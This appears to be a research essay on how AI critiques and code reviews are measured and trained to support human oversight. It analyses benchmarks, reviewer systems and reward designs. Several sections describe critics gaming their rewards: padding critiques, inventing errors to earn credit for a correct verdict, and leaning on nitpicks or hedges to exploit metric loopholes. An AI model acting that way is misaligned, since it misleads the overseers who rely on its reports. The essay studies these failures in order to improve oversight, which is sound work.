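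For 120-minute bugs, then, the strict filter is worth using, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not. For 6,000-minute flaws, none of the four is close to being worth using. Filters look better if the overseer would never have read all 100 remarks, but Yu and colleagues argue that losing a good remark does much more harm than letting a poor one through. Their percentages also count every good remark equally, so they don't show whether the lost ones were trivial or serious. Even the strict filter would raise precision in this example only from 20% to 28%.

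Du and colleagues got much better results with Tencent's warnings. In their best filter, static analysis works out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and a model judges whether they can all hold at once. Depending on the model, the filter removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs. Models with only a basic prompt removed 26% to 52% of the false alarms and kept 62% to 84% of the real bugs.

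Keeping 88% of the 105 bugs means losing about 13. The filter also removes about 308 false alarms, each of which would have taken two people 10 minutes each. That saves about 103 hours, or roughly eight hours per lost bug, so the filter is not worth using if a missed bug causes more than a day's work. Du and colleagues note that companies expect to keep at least 90% of real bugs, which none of the models achieved.

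They therefore suggest replacing one of the two rounds of human inspection with the filter. If it replaced the second round, a real bug would be missed only when both a person and the filter had rejected it.

The warnings that every filter misjudged were in functions about 96 lines longer than average, with 21 more conditional statements. Human readers are also most likely to miss flaws in complex code, so a filter may discard some of the remarks an overseer needs most.

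### Cloudflare's system

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that combines most of these methods. The company, which runs internet infrastructure, first tried several existing AI review tools but found them too inflexible. It then gave a model the changed code and asked it to find bugs. The model returned a flood of vague suggestions and reports of errors that didn't exist, including advice to "consider adding error handling" to functions that already had it.

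The system that replaced it uses up to seven specialist reviewers, for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each grades its findings as critical, warning or suggestion. A more capable model, the coordinator, merges duplicates and drops nitpicks, speculation and false alarms. It checks uncertain findings against the source code. Small changes get fewer reviewers, but any change to security-related files gets the full set, which is sensible because a missed flaw there would do more harm.

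The system is biased toward approval. It approves a change with one warning and blocks changes only for critical findings or risks to live services. A human reviewer can override a block by commenting "break glass".

Cloudflare found that the most valuable instructions were those about what to leave out. Its security reviewer, for example, should not report "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions" or problems in unchanged code that the change doesn't affect. Both exclusions reduce noise, but either could also keep a severe flaw from being reported. The bug in the "/safedir" function does harm only if the server has another directory whose name starts the same way, which a model might well consider unlikely. The reviewer also has instructions to report path traversal bugs like this one, so the outcome would depend on which instruction it followed. Anthropic's *Bringing Code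 Review to Claude Code* describes a bug that the company's reviewer found in code next to a change in TrueNAS, a storage system. The bug was silently wiping stored encryption keys at every synchronization. It predated the change, so a reviewer that read Cloudflare's second exclusion strictly might not have reported it.

From March 10 to April 9, 2026, Cloudflare's system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and made 159,103 findings. It averaged about 1.2 findings per review, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low. The average per change was 3.3 because the system reviews a change again after each update, but this count includes unfixed problems that it reported more than once. In the breakdown by reviewer, 55% of the findings were suggestions and 5% were critical. The average review cost $1.19, compared with $15 to $25 for Anthropic's.

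Engineers used the override on 288 changes, or 0.6%, and Cloudflare is prouder of this figure than of any other. But engineers only need to override a review that blocks a change, so the rate would also be low if the system rarely blocked anything. The share of blocked changes that engineers overrode would be more informative. Cloudflare doesn't report precision, recall or how often engineers acted on the findings. It concedes that the reviewers struggle with bugs that depend on precise timing and with changes that break other systems, both of which can be severe.

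Cloudflare could find out whether its filters discard serious flaws by having engineers review a random sample of the findings that the coordinator drops. If 1% of the dropped findings were serious flaws, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing the sample would take about 50 hours at 10 minutes per finding.

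## Measuring the quality of critiques

A reviewer that never blocked a change would score very well on Cloudflare's override rate, because there would be nothing to override. Most measures of critiques have a similar loophole, so a developer who picks or trains a critic by a single measure may end up with a critic that exploits that measure's loophole.

Suppose four critics review the same 100 code changes, of which 40 have one serious flaw each and 60 are sound. Detection is the share of the serious flaws that a critic reports. Precision is the share of its remarks that report a real flaw, however small. The share acted on is the share of remarks that lead the developer to edit the code. For the last column, an overseer reads up to three randomly chosen remarks on each change and rejects the change only if one of them reports its serious flaw.

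| Critic | Remarks | Detection | Precision | Share acted on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lists | 2,000 | 90% | 15% | 10% | 65 |
| Near silence | 2 | 5% | 100% | 50% | 62 |
| Easy nitpicks | 300 | 0% | 95% | 90% | 60 |
| Focused | 50 | 60% | 70% | 60% | 84 |

Each of the first three critics ranks first on one of the usual measures, while the focused critic ranks first only in the last column. Yet the first three barely help the overseer, who would make 60 correct decisions by accepting every change unread. The long lists contain 36 of the serious flaws, but they have 20 remarks per change, and the remarks the overseer reads include only about five of those flaws.

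### Readers' ratings

The easiest measure is which critique readers prefer. Ratings can reflect everything a reader cares about, including clarity and tone, but readers can only rate what they notice. A long critique looks thorough, a generic one sounds sensible, and a hedged one is hard to catch in a mistake. A missing flaw is invisible to anyone who hasn't found it independently. (OpenAI partly avoided this problem with CriticGPT by asking the person who had inserted the bug to rate the critiques.)

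Readers also disagree with one another. To test scoring methods for SWR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues had three experts choose the better review in each of 1,000 pairs. Judging from the published agreement scores, any two experts made the same choice about four times in five.

The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between reviews in two ways. When it gave each review an overall score from 1 to 10, it agreed with an expert about 70% of the time. When it counted the known problems each review found and the false alarms it raised, it agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other. Checking reviews against a list therefore predicted the experts' preferences better than giving them overall scores.

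BLEU, an older score based on how much wording a text shares with a human-written one, did worse than guessing. In about two out of three cases, the review with the higher BLEU score was the one the experts liked less. Zeng and colleagues found that older models got high BLEU scores with short, ambiguous comments that resembled human chat but didn't identify a defect.

### Detecting a reference flaw

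A detection test gives the critic a piece of work with a known flaw and checks whether the critique reports it. In CR-Bench-v2, the best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini with self-revision, each detected about a third of the known bugs. They found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs but only 27% and 26% of the medium-severity ones.

If we measured only detection, these two critics would look about equal. GPT-5-mini found slightly more of the bugs (33.7% versus 33.0%), but Pereira and colleagues report that the share of its remarks that judges considered useful was 17 percentage points lower.

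Hedged remarks receive full credit on this measure, and generic ones sometimes can. CR-Bench's judges credit a remark that identifies the known bug or directly relates to it, so a lenient judge might accept "path handling could be safer".

A stricter test is whether the critic explains the error correctly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected worked solutions to hard questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Some of the solutions are correct, and experts located or described the errors in most of the others. A model judges whether each solution is correct and explains any error it finds. Another model then checks whether the explanation matches the expert's. These are some of the results for flawed material:

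| Material | Best model explains the error | Human experts explain the error |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Sentences in answers about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Arguments about whether a Python program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The models are from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. The last row shows why a correct verdict isn't enough. A critic can rightly call a program broken for a reason unrelated to the bug, and an overseer who checks that reason may conclude that the program is fine. But the low human score suggests that experts often disagreed about what was wrong with these arguments.

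Some models were much better at judging solutions than at explaining what was wrong with them. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o judged solutions about as accurately as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini did, but it explained the errors in the solutions less well.

### Precision, recall and F1

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

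This score is high only when both measures are high. If we use the detection rate as recall, the focused critic in the first table scores 65%, the critic that writes long lists 26%, the nearly silent critic 10% and the nitpicking critic 0%.

MetaCritique, which Shichao Sun and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to critiques of any text. It splits a critique into single claims. Precision is the share of these claims that are true, and recall is the share of the claims in a reference critique that the critic also makes. Recchia and colleagues note that MetaCritique's scores track human judgments better than direct ratings by GPT-4 do. But a generic remark counts as a true claim, so it raises precision.

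SWR-Bench scores code reviews by F1. To build it, Zeng and colleagues collected changes to 12 popular Python projects and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the problems that human reviewers had raised. They kept a change only if three separate extractions agreed, and graduate students then checked a sample by hand. The final set has 500 changes with at least one substantial problem and 500 with none, where any remark counts as a false alarm.

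The best tool in the main comparison, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 19.4%. It reached 20.9% with GPT-5, and 23.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro merged five of its own reviews. Both models are also from 2025.

Including sound changes in a benchmark greatly lowers measured precision. PR-Review's precision was 30% on changes with exactly one known problem, but only 17% across the whole set. A benchmark of only flawed changes would therefore make a critic look more precise than it is in practice, where many changes are sound.

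To see why precision was so low, the team examined 100 of PR-Review's false alarms about how code behaves:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Ignored the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treated a large change as a risk in itself | 17% |
| Too vague to act on | 16% |
| Didn't know the project's conventions | 13% |
| Objected to a deliberate departure from usual practice | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

In one case, the tool warned that unpacking a variable could crash the program, although the same change had built that variable in a form safe to unpack. The vague remarks are also failures, but they are often true, so counting them as false alarms mixes them up with wrong remarks.

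F1 can also give the same score to critics that would be very different to work with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, tested models on 200 changes in ten programming languages. The remarks per change below are calculated from their published figures:

| Critic | Remarks per change | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet in Claude Code | 1.9 | 10.1% | 39.9% | 16.1% |
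| GLM-4.7, changed code only | 18 | 27.6% | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2, changed code only | 50 | 47.1% | 7.0% | 12.2% |

Claude and GLM have almost the same F1, but GLM made more than nine times as many remarks. Claude would suit a busy programmer better, while GLM would suit an organization that pays people to check every warning.

### Real flaws that count as false alarms

All these benchmarks need a list of the real flaws, and the lists are incomplete. When a critic reports a real flaw that the annotators missed, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

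AACR-Bench shows how much a list of known flaws can miss. Human reviews of its 200 code changes yielded 391 confirmed issues. The team then had six models review the same changes and asked 80 engineers to check the models' comments, with at least two checking each one. This added 1,114 issues, raising the total to 1,505. A critic that reported exactly those 1,114 issues would have had 0% precision against the original list and 100% against the expanded one.

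The longer list has its own bias because the five models the team tested were among the six that helped write it. It is therefore more likely to contain flaws that these models tend to find than flaws that only a newer model would notice.

Incomplete lists of flaws lower scores most for critics that find what people overlook, which are the critics that oversight needs most. Incomplete lists can also make recall look too high, because critics aren't penalized for missing unlisted flaws.

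Studies differ in how they treat valid criticisms that aren't in the answer key. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores reviews against 150 planted errors and acknowledges that it counts a correct report of any other error as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) doesn't report precision, on the grounds that the figure would be misleading, but a critic could then pad its reviews without lowering its score. CR-Bench doesn't penalize remarks it classes as valid suggestions, but that category also includes points of style.

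The labels for whole programs can be wrong too. Averaged over Jin and Chen's five models and three sets of Python tasks, the false-rejection rate was 41.9% when models were asked only for a verdict and 60.7% when they were also asked for an explanation and fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the experiment with six AI reviewers on audited versions of the tasks and found rates of only 10.6% and 16.0%. Asking for an explanation and fix still raised the rate, but by far less than Jin and Chen had reported. Bad labels may not explain all of the difference between the studies, because the replication may have used better models. Even after the audit, many of the rejections counted as false were of programs that really were defective.

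Checking a random sample of the remarks that match nothing on the list is a partial remedy that takes little work. Suppose 20% of a critic's remarks match, and engineers find that 30% of the sampled others are also right. Precision is then about 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 44%. Zeng and colleagues' hand analysis could have provided such an estimate, but it had no category for remarks that were right. Either there were almost no such remarks, or the team was looking for reasons the tool was wrong and didn't consider that it might be right.

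### What developers act on

A benchmark can do without a list by checking which remarks developers act on. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does this for about 500,000 accepted changes on GitHub and adds new ones daily. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, extracts the reviewer's suggestions and the developer's later edits and replies, then matches them. Precision is the share of suggestions that match something the developer addressed. Recall is the share of addressed issues that the reviewer had raised.

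Which tool ranks first depends on the measure. Between March 21 and April 20, 2026, Cubic had the highest precision (75.5%) and F1 (57.6%), while CodeRabbit had the highest recall (49.9%). CodeRabbit also narrowly led on F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. Ten of the 15 tools ranked in the top five on at least one of five measures.

These precision figures are far higher than most field rates of people acting on comments, partly because the benchmark leaves out changes where nobody responded to the review. More than half of accepted changes showed no human activity after the review. Leaving them out is reasonable, because silence could mean that the remarks were useless or that nobody read them, but the scores then measure reviewers only when somebody is paying attention.

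A critic could do well on this measure by sticking to easy nitpicks, because a developer can correct a typo in seconds. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues checked the measure in two ways:

- Experts judged 150 comments without knowing how the developers had responded. They considered 60.7% of them real issues, and tools with higher precision in the benchmark tended to do better with the experts too.
- The benchmark's ranking of tools by precision resembled the ranking on 50 changes with 136 expert-labeled issues. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings, though with only 11 tools the true value could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.94. The rankings by F1 were unrelated.

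Both checks suggest that developers tend to act on real issues. Neither rules out nitpicks, because a misspelled comment is a real issue.

For oversight, the measure has two larger gaps. The benchmark includes only accepted changes, so a critic gets no credit for persuading someone to reject a dangerous change. The score also leaves out any flaw that neither the critic nor the developer notices.

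(Most of the team works for Martian, which runs the benchmark. Two members work for Greptile and Augment, whose review tools it ranks, and Greptile came second on precision.)

### Whether the work improves

Another approach is to give the critique to the author and test whether the revised work is better. This suits code, because hidden tests can show whether a program works correctly. The approach also does not penalize a critic for reporting flaws that no annotator listed.

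In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic that interrupts AI agents while they program. It raises one problem at a time, with evidence, a correction and a criterion for when the problem is solved. It also tracks separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem went away. In one example, an agent added the check the critic suggested, but the test still failed. A measure based on the share of remarks acted on would have counted that remark as a success.

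With the critic, the model Qwen3.8-27B completed 73.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 65.9% without it. An average like this can hide harm, so Mei and colleagues report two other rates:

- The rescue rate is the share of tasks solved with the critic, among those the agent never solved without it.
- The regression rate is the share of tasks failed with the critic, among those the agent always solved without it.

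Stronger agents had higher rates of both. Mei and colleagues suggest that they act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

The rescue rate is a share of the tasks an agent fails without the critic, and the regression rate is a share of the tasks it solves, so the same critic can raise one agent's total and leave another's unchanged. Suppose the rescue rate is 20% and the regression rate is 5%. If an agent never solves 40 of 100 tasks without the critic and always solves the other 60, the critic rescues eight and spoils three. If a stronger agent never solves 20 and always solves 80, the critic rescues four and spoils four.

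Opera's critic normally submits each remark to a second check before the agent sees it. Without this check and a similar one before a problem is closed, criticism improved the agent's results on Terminal-Bench by 2.6 percentage points instead of 7.9. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the gain fell from 8.9 points to 4.5.

A padded critique can do well on this measure if the agent receiving it is good at ignoring bad advice. Even a generic "check your work again" may help, because it gives the agent more time to think. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE when it acted as its own critic, but Mei and colleagues note that they didn't compare this with an agent that had the same extra computation. A fair test of a critic should include a control that gets an empty critique and the same computation.

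Improvement is also a different goal from oversight. A critique that helps a willing author fix a program may not help an overseer decide whether to accept the program.

### Work without known flaws

Research proposals and policy plans have no hidden tests, and experts often disagree about their flaws. One option is to score a critique by how well it predicts what an independent reviewer wrote about the same work. The score is

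log₂ (probability of the other review given the critique / probability without it)

Both probabilities come from a language model that has read the work. Suppose the model assigns a 10% probability to the other reviewer mentioning the problem with /safedir_private, then raises it to 80% after reading the critique. If the other reviewer did mention the problem, the critique scores log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits.

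Padding shouldn't raise this score. Repeating a remark adds nothing because the probability is already 80%. "Error handling could be more robust" also adds nothing if the model already predicted that most reviewers would write it, even if the other reviewer did, so the score in effect includes the swap test for generic remarks.

The score also gives the critic a reason to hedge honestly. Suppose a hedged version of the remark raises the probability only to 60%. It earns 2.6 bits if the other reviewer mentions the problem, which is less than the plain version earns, but it loses only 1.2 bits instead of 2.2 if they don't. The plain version scores higher on average only if the other reviewer mentions such problems more than about 71% of the time.

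Shengwei Xu and colleagues proposed a score of this kind in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024). They reported that it was harder to inflate this score than GPT-4o's ratings by rewording or lengthening a review. The score's main weakness is that it measures agreement with another reviewer instead of truth. Two reviewers who make the same nitpick or mistake both score well, and a critic may get no credit for spotting a serious flaw that the other reviewer missed.

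Another option is to compare judgments with those of a panel of experts. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and came from strongly confident researchers. Other researchers would agree on the higher-scored proposal an estimated 77% of the time. In August 2026, the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically close to guessing.

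TASTE tests verdicts, but it could also test critiques if overseers chose between the proposals with and without the critiques. The results would be hard to interpret because, with 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The selection of pairs also removed the close calls, where a critique might make the most difference. That was reasonable, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, but it limits the benchmark to the easier comparisons.

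Planting flaws in proposals gives clearer answers. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used experiments from published machine-learning papers to make 1,858 pairs, each containing a reconstructed proposal and a copy with one methodological flaw. Opus 5 picked the sounder version 77.9% of the time. Based on a human check, an estimated 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark. Models tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. An AI judge that scores critiques could likewise favor a detailed critique that reports a nonexistent flaw.

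### The overseer's decisions

Critiques exist to help an overseer accept good work and reject bad work, so the most direct measure of their quality is how often the overseer decides correctly within a fixed time. Noise in a critique then lowers the score only as much as it keeps the overseer from deciding correctly in that time.

OpenAI came close to this when it gave contractors 20 minutes to choose between two programs. The critiques made no significant difference, which OpenAI could not have learned from ratings of the critiques alone.

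Researchers should report the overseer's accuracy on sound and flawed work separately, so that an overseer who accepts everything doesn't look accurate. They should also ask the overseer to name the flaw. Otherwise a critic could score well by writing only "reject this", if it is usually right and the overseer obeys. The score would then measure the critic's own judgment, and the overseer would have no protection when the critic is wrong.

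Rescue and regression rates would be useful here too. An improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75% could mean that the critiques corrected five decisions in 100 and spoiled none, or that they corrected 15 and spoiled ten. The second result is much more dangerous, especially if the spoiled decisions involve severe flaws.

The main drawback of measuring people's decisions is the expense. At 20 minutes per decision and $100 an hour, detecting a drop in correct rejections from 80% to 70% would cost about $19,000, since it takes about 580 decisions across both groups. Detecting a drop to 75% would take about 2,200 decisions and cost roughly $73,000. By contrast, scoring a tool on all 1,000 SWR-Bench changes costs about $1.57 in model fees. Few developers would pay for a trial with people every time they changed a critic's instructions.

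The result also depends on who the overseer is. A newcomer may avoid a serious mistake because of a remark that the project's maintainer would learn nothing from, but may not understand a terse remark that the maintainer would understand at once. A critic's score with paid contractors is therefore weak evidence of how well the critic would help its actual users.

Using AI models as overseers can make frequent testing affordable. Recchia and colleagues suggest using weaker models as judges on datasets like theirs, where the right answers are known. Reading time doesn't limit a model as it does a person, so researchers could show the model only as much of each critique as a person could read in the time available. They would still need occasional trials with people to check whether the critics that help the model most also help human overseers most.

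## Training critics

A flaw in a measure of critique quality does more damage once developers train on that measure. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A benchmark that overrates padding makes padded critics look good, but training on the same scores can also make concise critics pad their critiques.

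The fourth premise of the argument from noise is that the usual ways of measuring and training critics do not correct the noise. Some training methods correct part of it, and others probably add to it.

### What raters reward

Many rewards come from raters, people or AI models that compare outputs and choose the better one. CriticGPT's reward model, for example, learned from contractors' ratings. Raters tend to choose longer text. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who found that people see longer summaries as better, and Saito and colleagues (2023), who found that AI judges prefer longer answers. In its own tests, four AI judges chose the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time, although the chosen summaries were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the rejected ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*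 (2026) found that AI judges ranked an answer to a medical question 1.31 places higher for each doubling of its length.

Longer answers may be better, so these figures don't prove that the judges are biased. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, which uses pairs of answers that people considered equally good but an AI judge did not. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of these pairs, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

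Not every rater has this bias. Two of the judges in that study favored long answers slightly less than people did. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three general-purpose models favored longer answers, but a model trained as a reward model showed no significant bias. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by testing a rater for the bias before using it.

Raters may also favor hedges. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They took a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4V and kept only pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

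The team then used AI-labeled pairs like these to train a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. This training increased the model's hedging to 2.3 times its earlier level. The count is per set of answers, not per word, so longer answers could explain some of the increase.

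In a more direct test, the team added hedges to 96 of the untrained model's answers without changing their claims. For example, "It is empty", about a bench, became "It appears to be empty". Three recent AI judges gave the rewritten answers slightly higher scores. The rewriting also added a stock opening and a filler sentence, so the hedges may not account for the whole increase.

Scores rose when answers were rewritten with hedges, even though the rewriting hedged true and false claims alike. The judges had flagged more than half of the original answers for describing things that weren't in the image, so a preference for hedges would be sensible if the hedges marked doubtful claims. It is unknown whether the same happens with critiques, since a judge of code reviews might prefer a confident tone.

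### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A developer can avoid raters' tastes by rewarding only correct verdicts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe what goes wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic, which it calls a verifier, to read a mathematical proof, list the problems and give a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs. If s is their score and s′ is the critic's, the reward was

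R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't depend on whether the listed problems exist. When a proof is flawed, the critic can earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the error.

To close this loophole, the team had mathematicians grade the critiques themselves and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their grades. It judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, multiplies the rest:

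R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in step 4, so the correct score is 0. Here are four possible critiques, with invented grades from the meta-verifier:

| Critique | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents an error in step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports the gap but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
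| Finds no problems | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying matters. If the developer averaged R_score and R_meta instead, the invented error would still earn 0.5.

An example from another critic shows how easily an invented error can pass for a real one. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find the first wrong step in solutions to math problems, using labels that record which step is wrong but not why. Their leading example is a problem about finding four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square. With x as the smallest integer, the solution sets the sum, 4x + 12, equal to y² and includes the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4.

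The paper presents this step as an error, but the claim in it is true. Because x is even, y can only be 6, 10, 14 and so on. (If y were 4, x would be 1, which is odd.) The paper's trained critic argues at length that the claim is too strong because y only has to be even. Someone could fairly object that the solution doesn't prove the claim, and that may be why the step counts as wrong, but the critic objects that the claim is false. A critic rewarded for locating the wrong step would still get full reward for this critique. The paper contrasts it with a short critique by an untrained model, which correctly accepted the claim, and calls the short one superficial.

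After DeepSeek added the meta-verifier to the reward, the meta-verifier's average quality grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But training against a judge usually raises that judge's grades, whether the critic learns to report real problems or only to write reports that the judge accepts. To tell these apart, mathematicians would need to grade critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

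There is some indirect evidence that the critic is good. DeepSeek used it to train a model that writes proofs, and mathematicians judged that this model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But this result doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

The improved reward still gives the critic no reason to look for a second fatal flaw, because one is enough to justify a score of 0. It also has no term for length or order, so a critique that puts the fatal flaw after eleven true but petty remarks could receive the same reward as one that reports only the flaw.

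### What other rewards leave unpunished

Other rewards have different gaps:

| The reward pays for | What can go unpunished |
|---|---|
| A critique that raters prefer | Padding, and missing flaws that the raters didn't know about |
| The right verdict on the work | Invented reasons |
| The right verdict and real problems | Nitpicks, and missing flaws that wouldn't change the verdict |
| A successful revision | Vague advice, and doing the author's work |
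| A successful revision and relevant advice | Advice that is relevant but still general |
| Confidence that matches accuracy | Trivial remarks that are certainly true |
| Shorter critiques | Missing evidence and unwarranted confidence |

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of a reward for successful revision on grade-school math problems, and none produced a satisfactory critic. In each version, a critic commented on another model's answer, that model revised it, and the reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct. Such a reward seems natural because useful criticism should lead to better work.

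The first reward is 1 if the revised answer is right. Another is 1 if a wrong answer is corrected but only 0.2 if a right answer stays right. To see what each reward encourages, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the critic objects, the answer's author corrects a wrong answer half the time and makes a right one wrong 30% of the time.

| Critic's choice | Chance the final answer is right | First reward | Reward that favors corrections |
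|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the answer | 70% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Object to it | 64% | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The first reward favors approving the answer and the other favors objecting, although the critic's knowledge is the same. Xi and colleagues observed this pattern in training. The first reward made critics too conservative, while the one that favors corrections made them too aggressive. In each case, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind. (The third reward, the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision, acted like the first.)

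Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic is rewarded only for judging correctly whether an answer is right. In the second, it is also rewarded when its critiques lead to successful revisions, and penalized for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The paper reports gains of 9.02% on familiar tasks and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones for a critic built on Qwen2.5-7B.

Even so, a successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was any good. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model criticize a larger one's attempts at IFEval, a test of following instructions such as word limits. They gave the larger model 16 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded:

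| Critique used for the revision | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 77.8% |
| Written about that attempt | 90.8% |
| Random, usually written about another attempt at the same task | 88.5% |
| Chosen, where possible, because it had spoiled a correct answer | 88.0% |

Most of the improvement occurred even with the critiques chosen for doing harm. The larger model probably benefited from a second try, whatever the critique, but the experiment had no group that revised without a critique. The critiques made more difference on a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger model solved 83.8% of these without revising, 83.3% after revising with the harmful critiques, and 90.4% when each critique was about the attempt being revised.

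Jin, Li and colleagues recognize that a correct revision can follow from a vague or irrelevant critique, so they keep a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. This should remove the worst filler. But they count general suggestions as useful, such as checking a boundary case, so some generic remarks will pass. They also use the surviving critiques to train the larger model, not the critic, so the critic doesn't learn to be more specific from the filtering.

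### Short guidance or detailed instructions

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained critics that interrupt an AI programmer every five or ten steps. Before training, one critic gave very generic criticism. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and it usually advised running the test script.

The team first trained small critics to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. An AI judge considered 67% of Claude's critiques both correct and specific, but only 29% of the small critics'. Another 53% of the small critics' critiques pointed in the right direction but lacked enough detail, and 18% pointed in the wrong direction. The team then used DPO on pairs in which one critique was correct and clear and the other was incorrect, unclear or both. This second round of training raised the share of tasks solved by each of the six AI programmers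 tested, by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence here that developers can train critics to be less vague, although some of the gain may come from rewarding correctness.

Training the small critics on short guidance worked slightly better than training them on detailed instructions, but the difference was only three tasks out of 500 with one programmer and six with another, which could easily be chance. With Claude Opus 4.6 itself as the critic, detailed critiques worked far better than short ones. The weaker of the two programmers solved 40.6% of tasks with detailed critiques and 26.8% with short ones.

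The detailed critiques helped largely because the programmer copied them. On 23 of 50 tasks, more than 30% of the lines in its final code came straight from the critic, compared with 1 of 50 when the guidance was short. Rewarding a strong critic for finished tasks would therefore encourage it to write the code itself. That may improve productivity, but it is bad for oversight because nobody has reviewed the critic's code.

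### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary training gives a model no reason to admit doubt. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, a reward for correct answers alone encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced an alternative called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

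R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. RLCR substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence that a model states while it is still reasoning.

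*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that replacing the Brier score with another common score, the logarithm of the probability, would create a perverse incentive because the logarithm's penalty has no limit. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithm, giving that answer with 50% confidence earns 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.19 on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. With the Brier score, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

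These methods train models to answer questions, but a critic also chooses how many remarks to make. When it reports its confidence honestly, a remark with probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is never negative. If the critic's reward is the sum over its remarks, adding doubtful ones never lowers its expected reward. Critic Y, which gave ten remarks 80% confidence and ninety remarks 2%, would earn 6.40 from the ten and 0.04 from the ninety.

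Averaging over remarks discourages padding but can reward critics for saying too little. Critic Y would average 0.64 with only its ten good remarks and 0.06 with all 100. But a critic could score 1 by making a single remark it was sure of, such as that a variable has a poor name.

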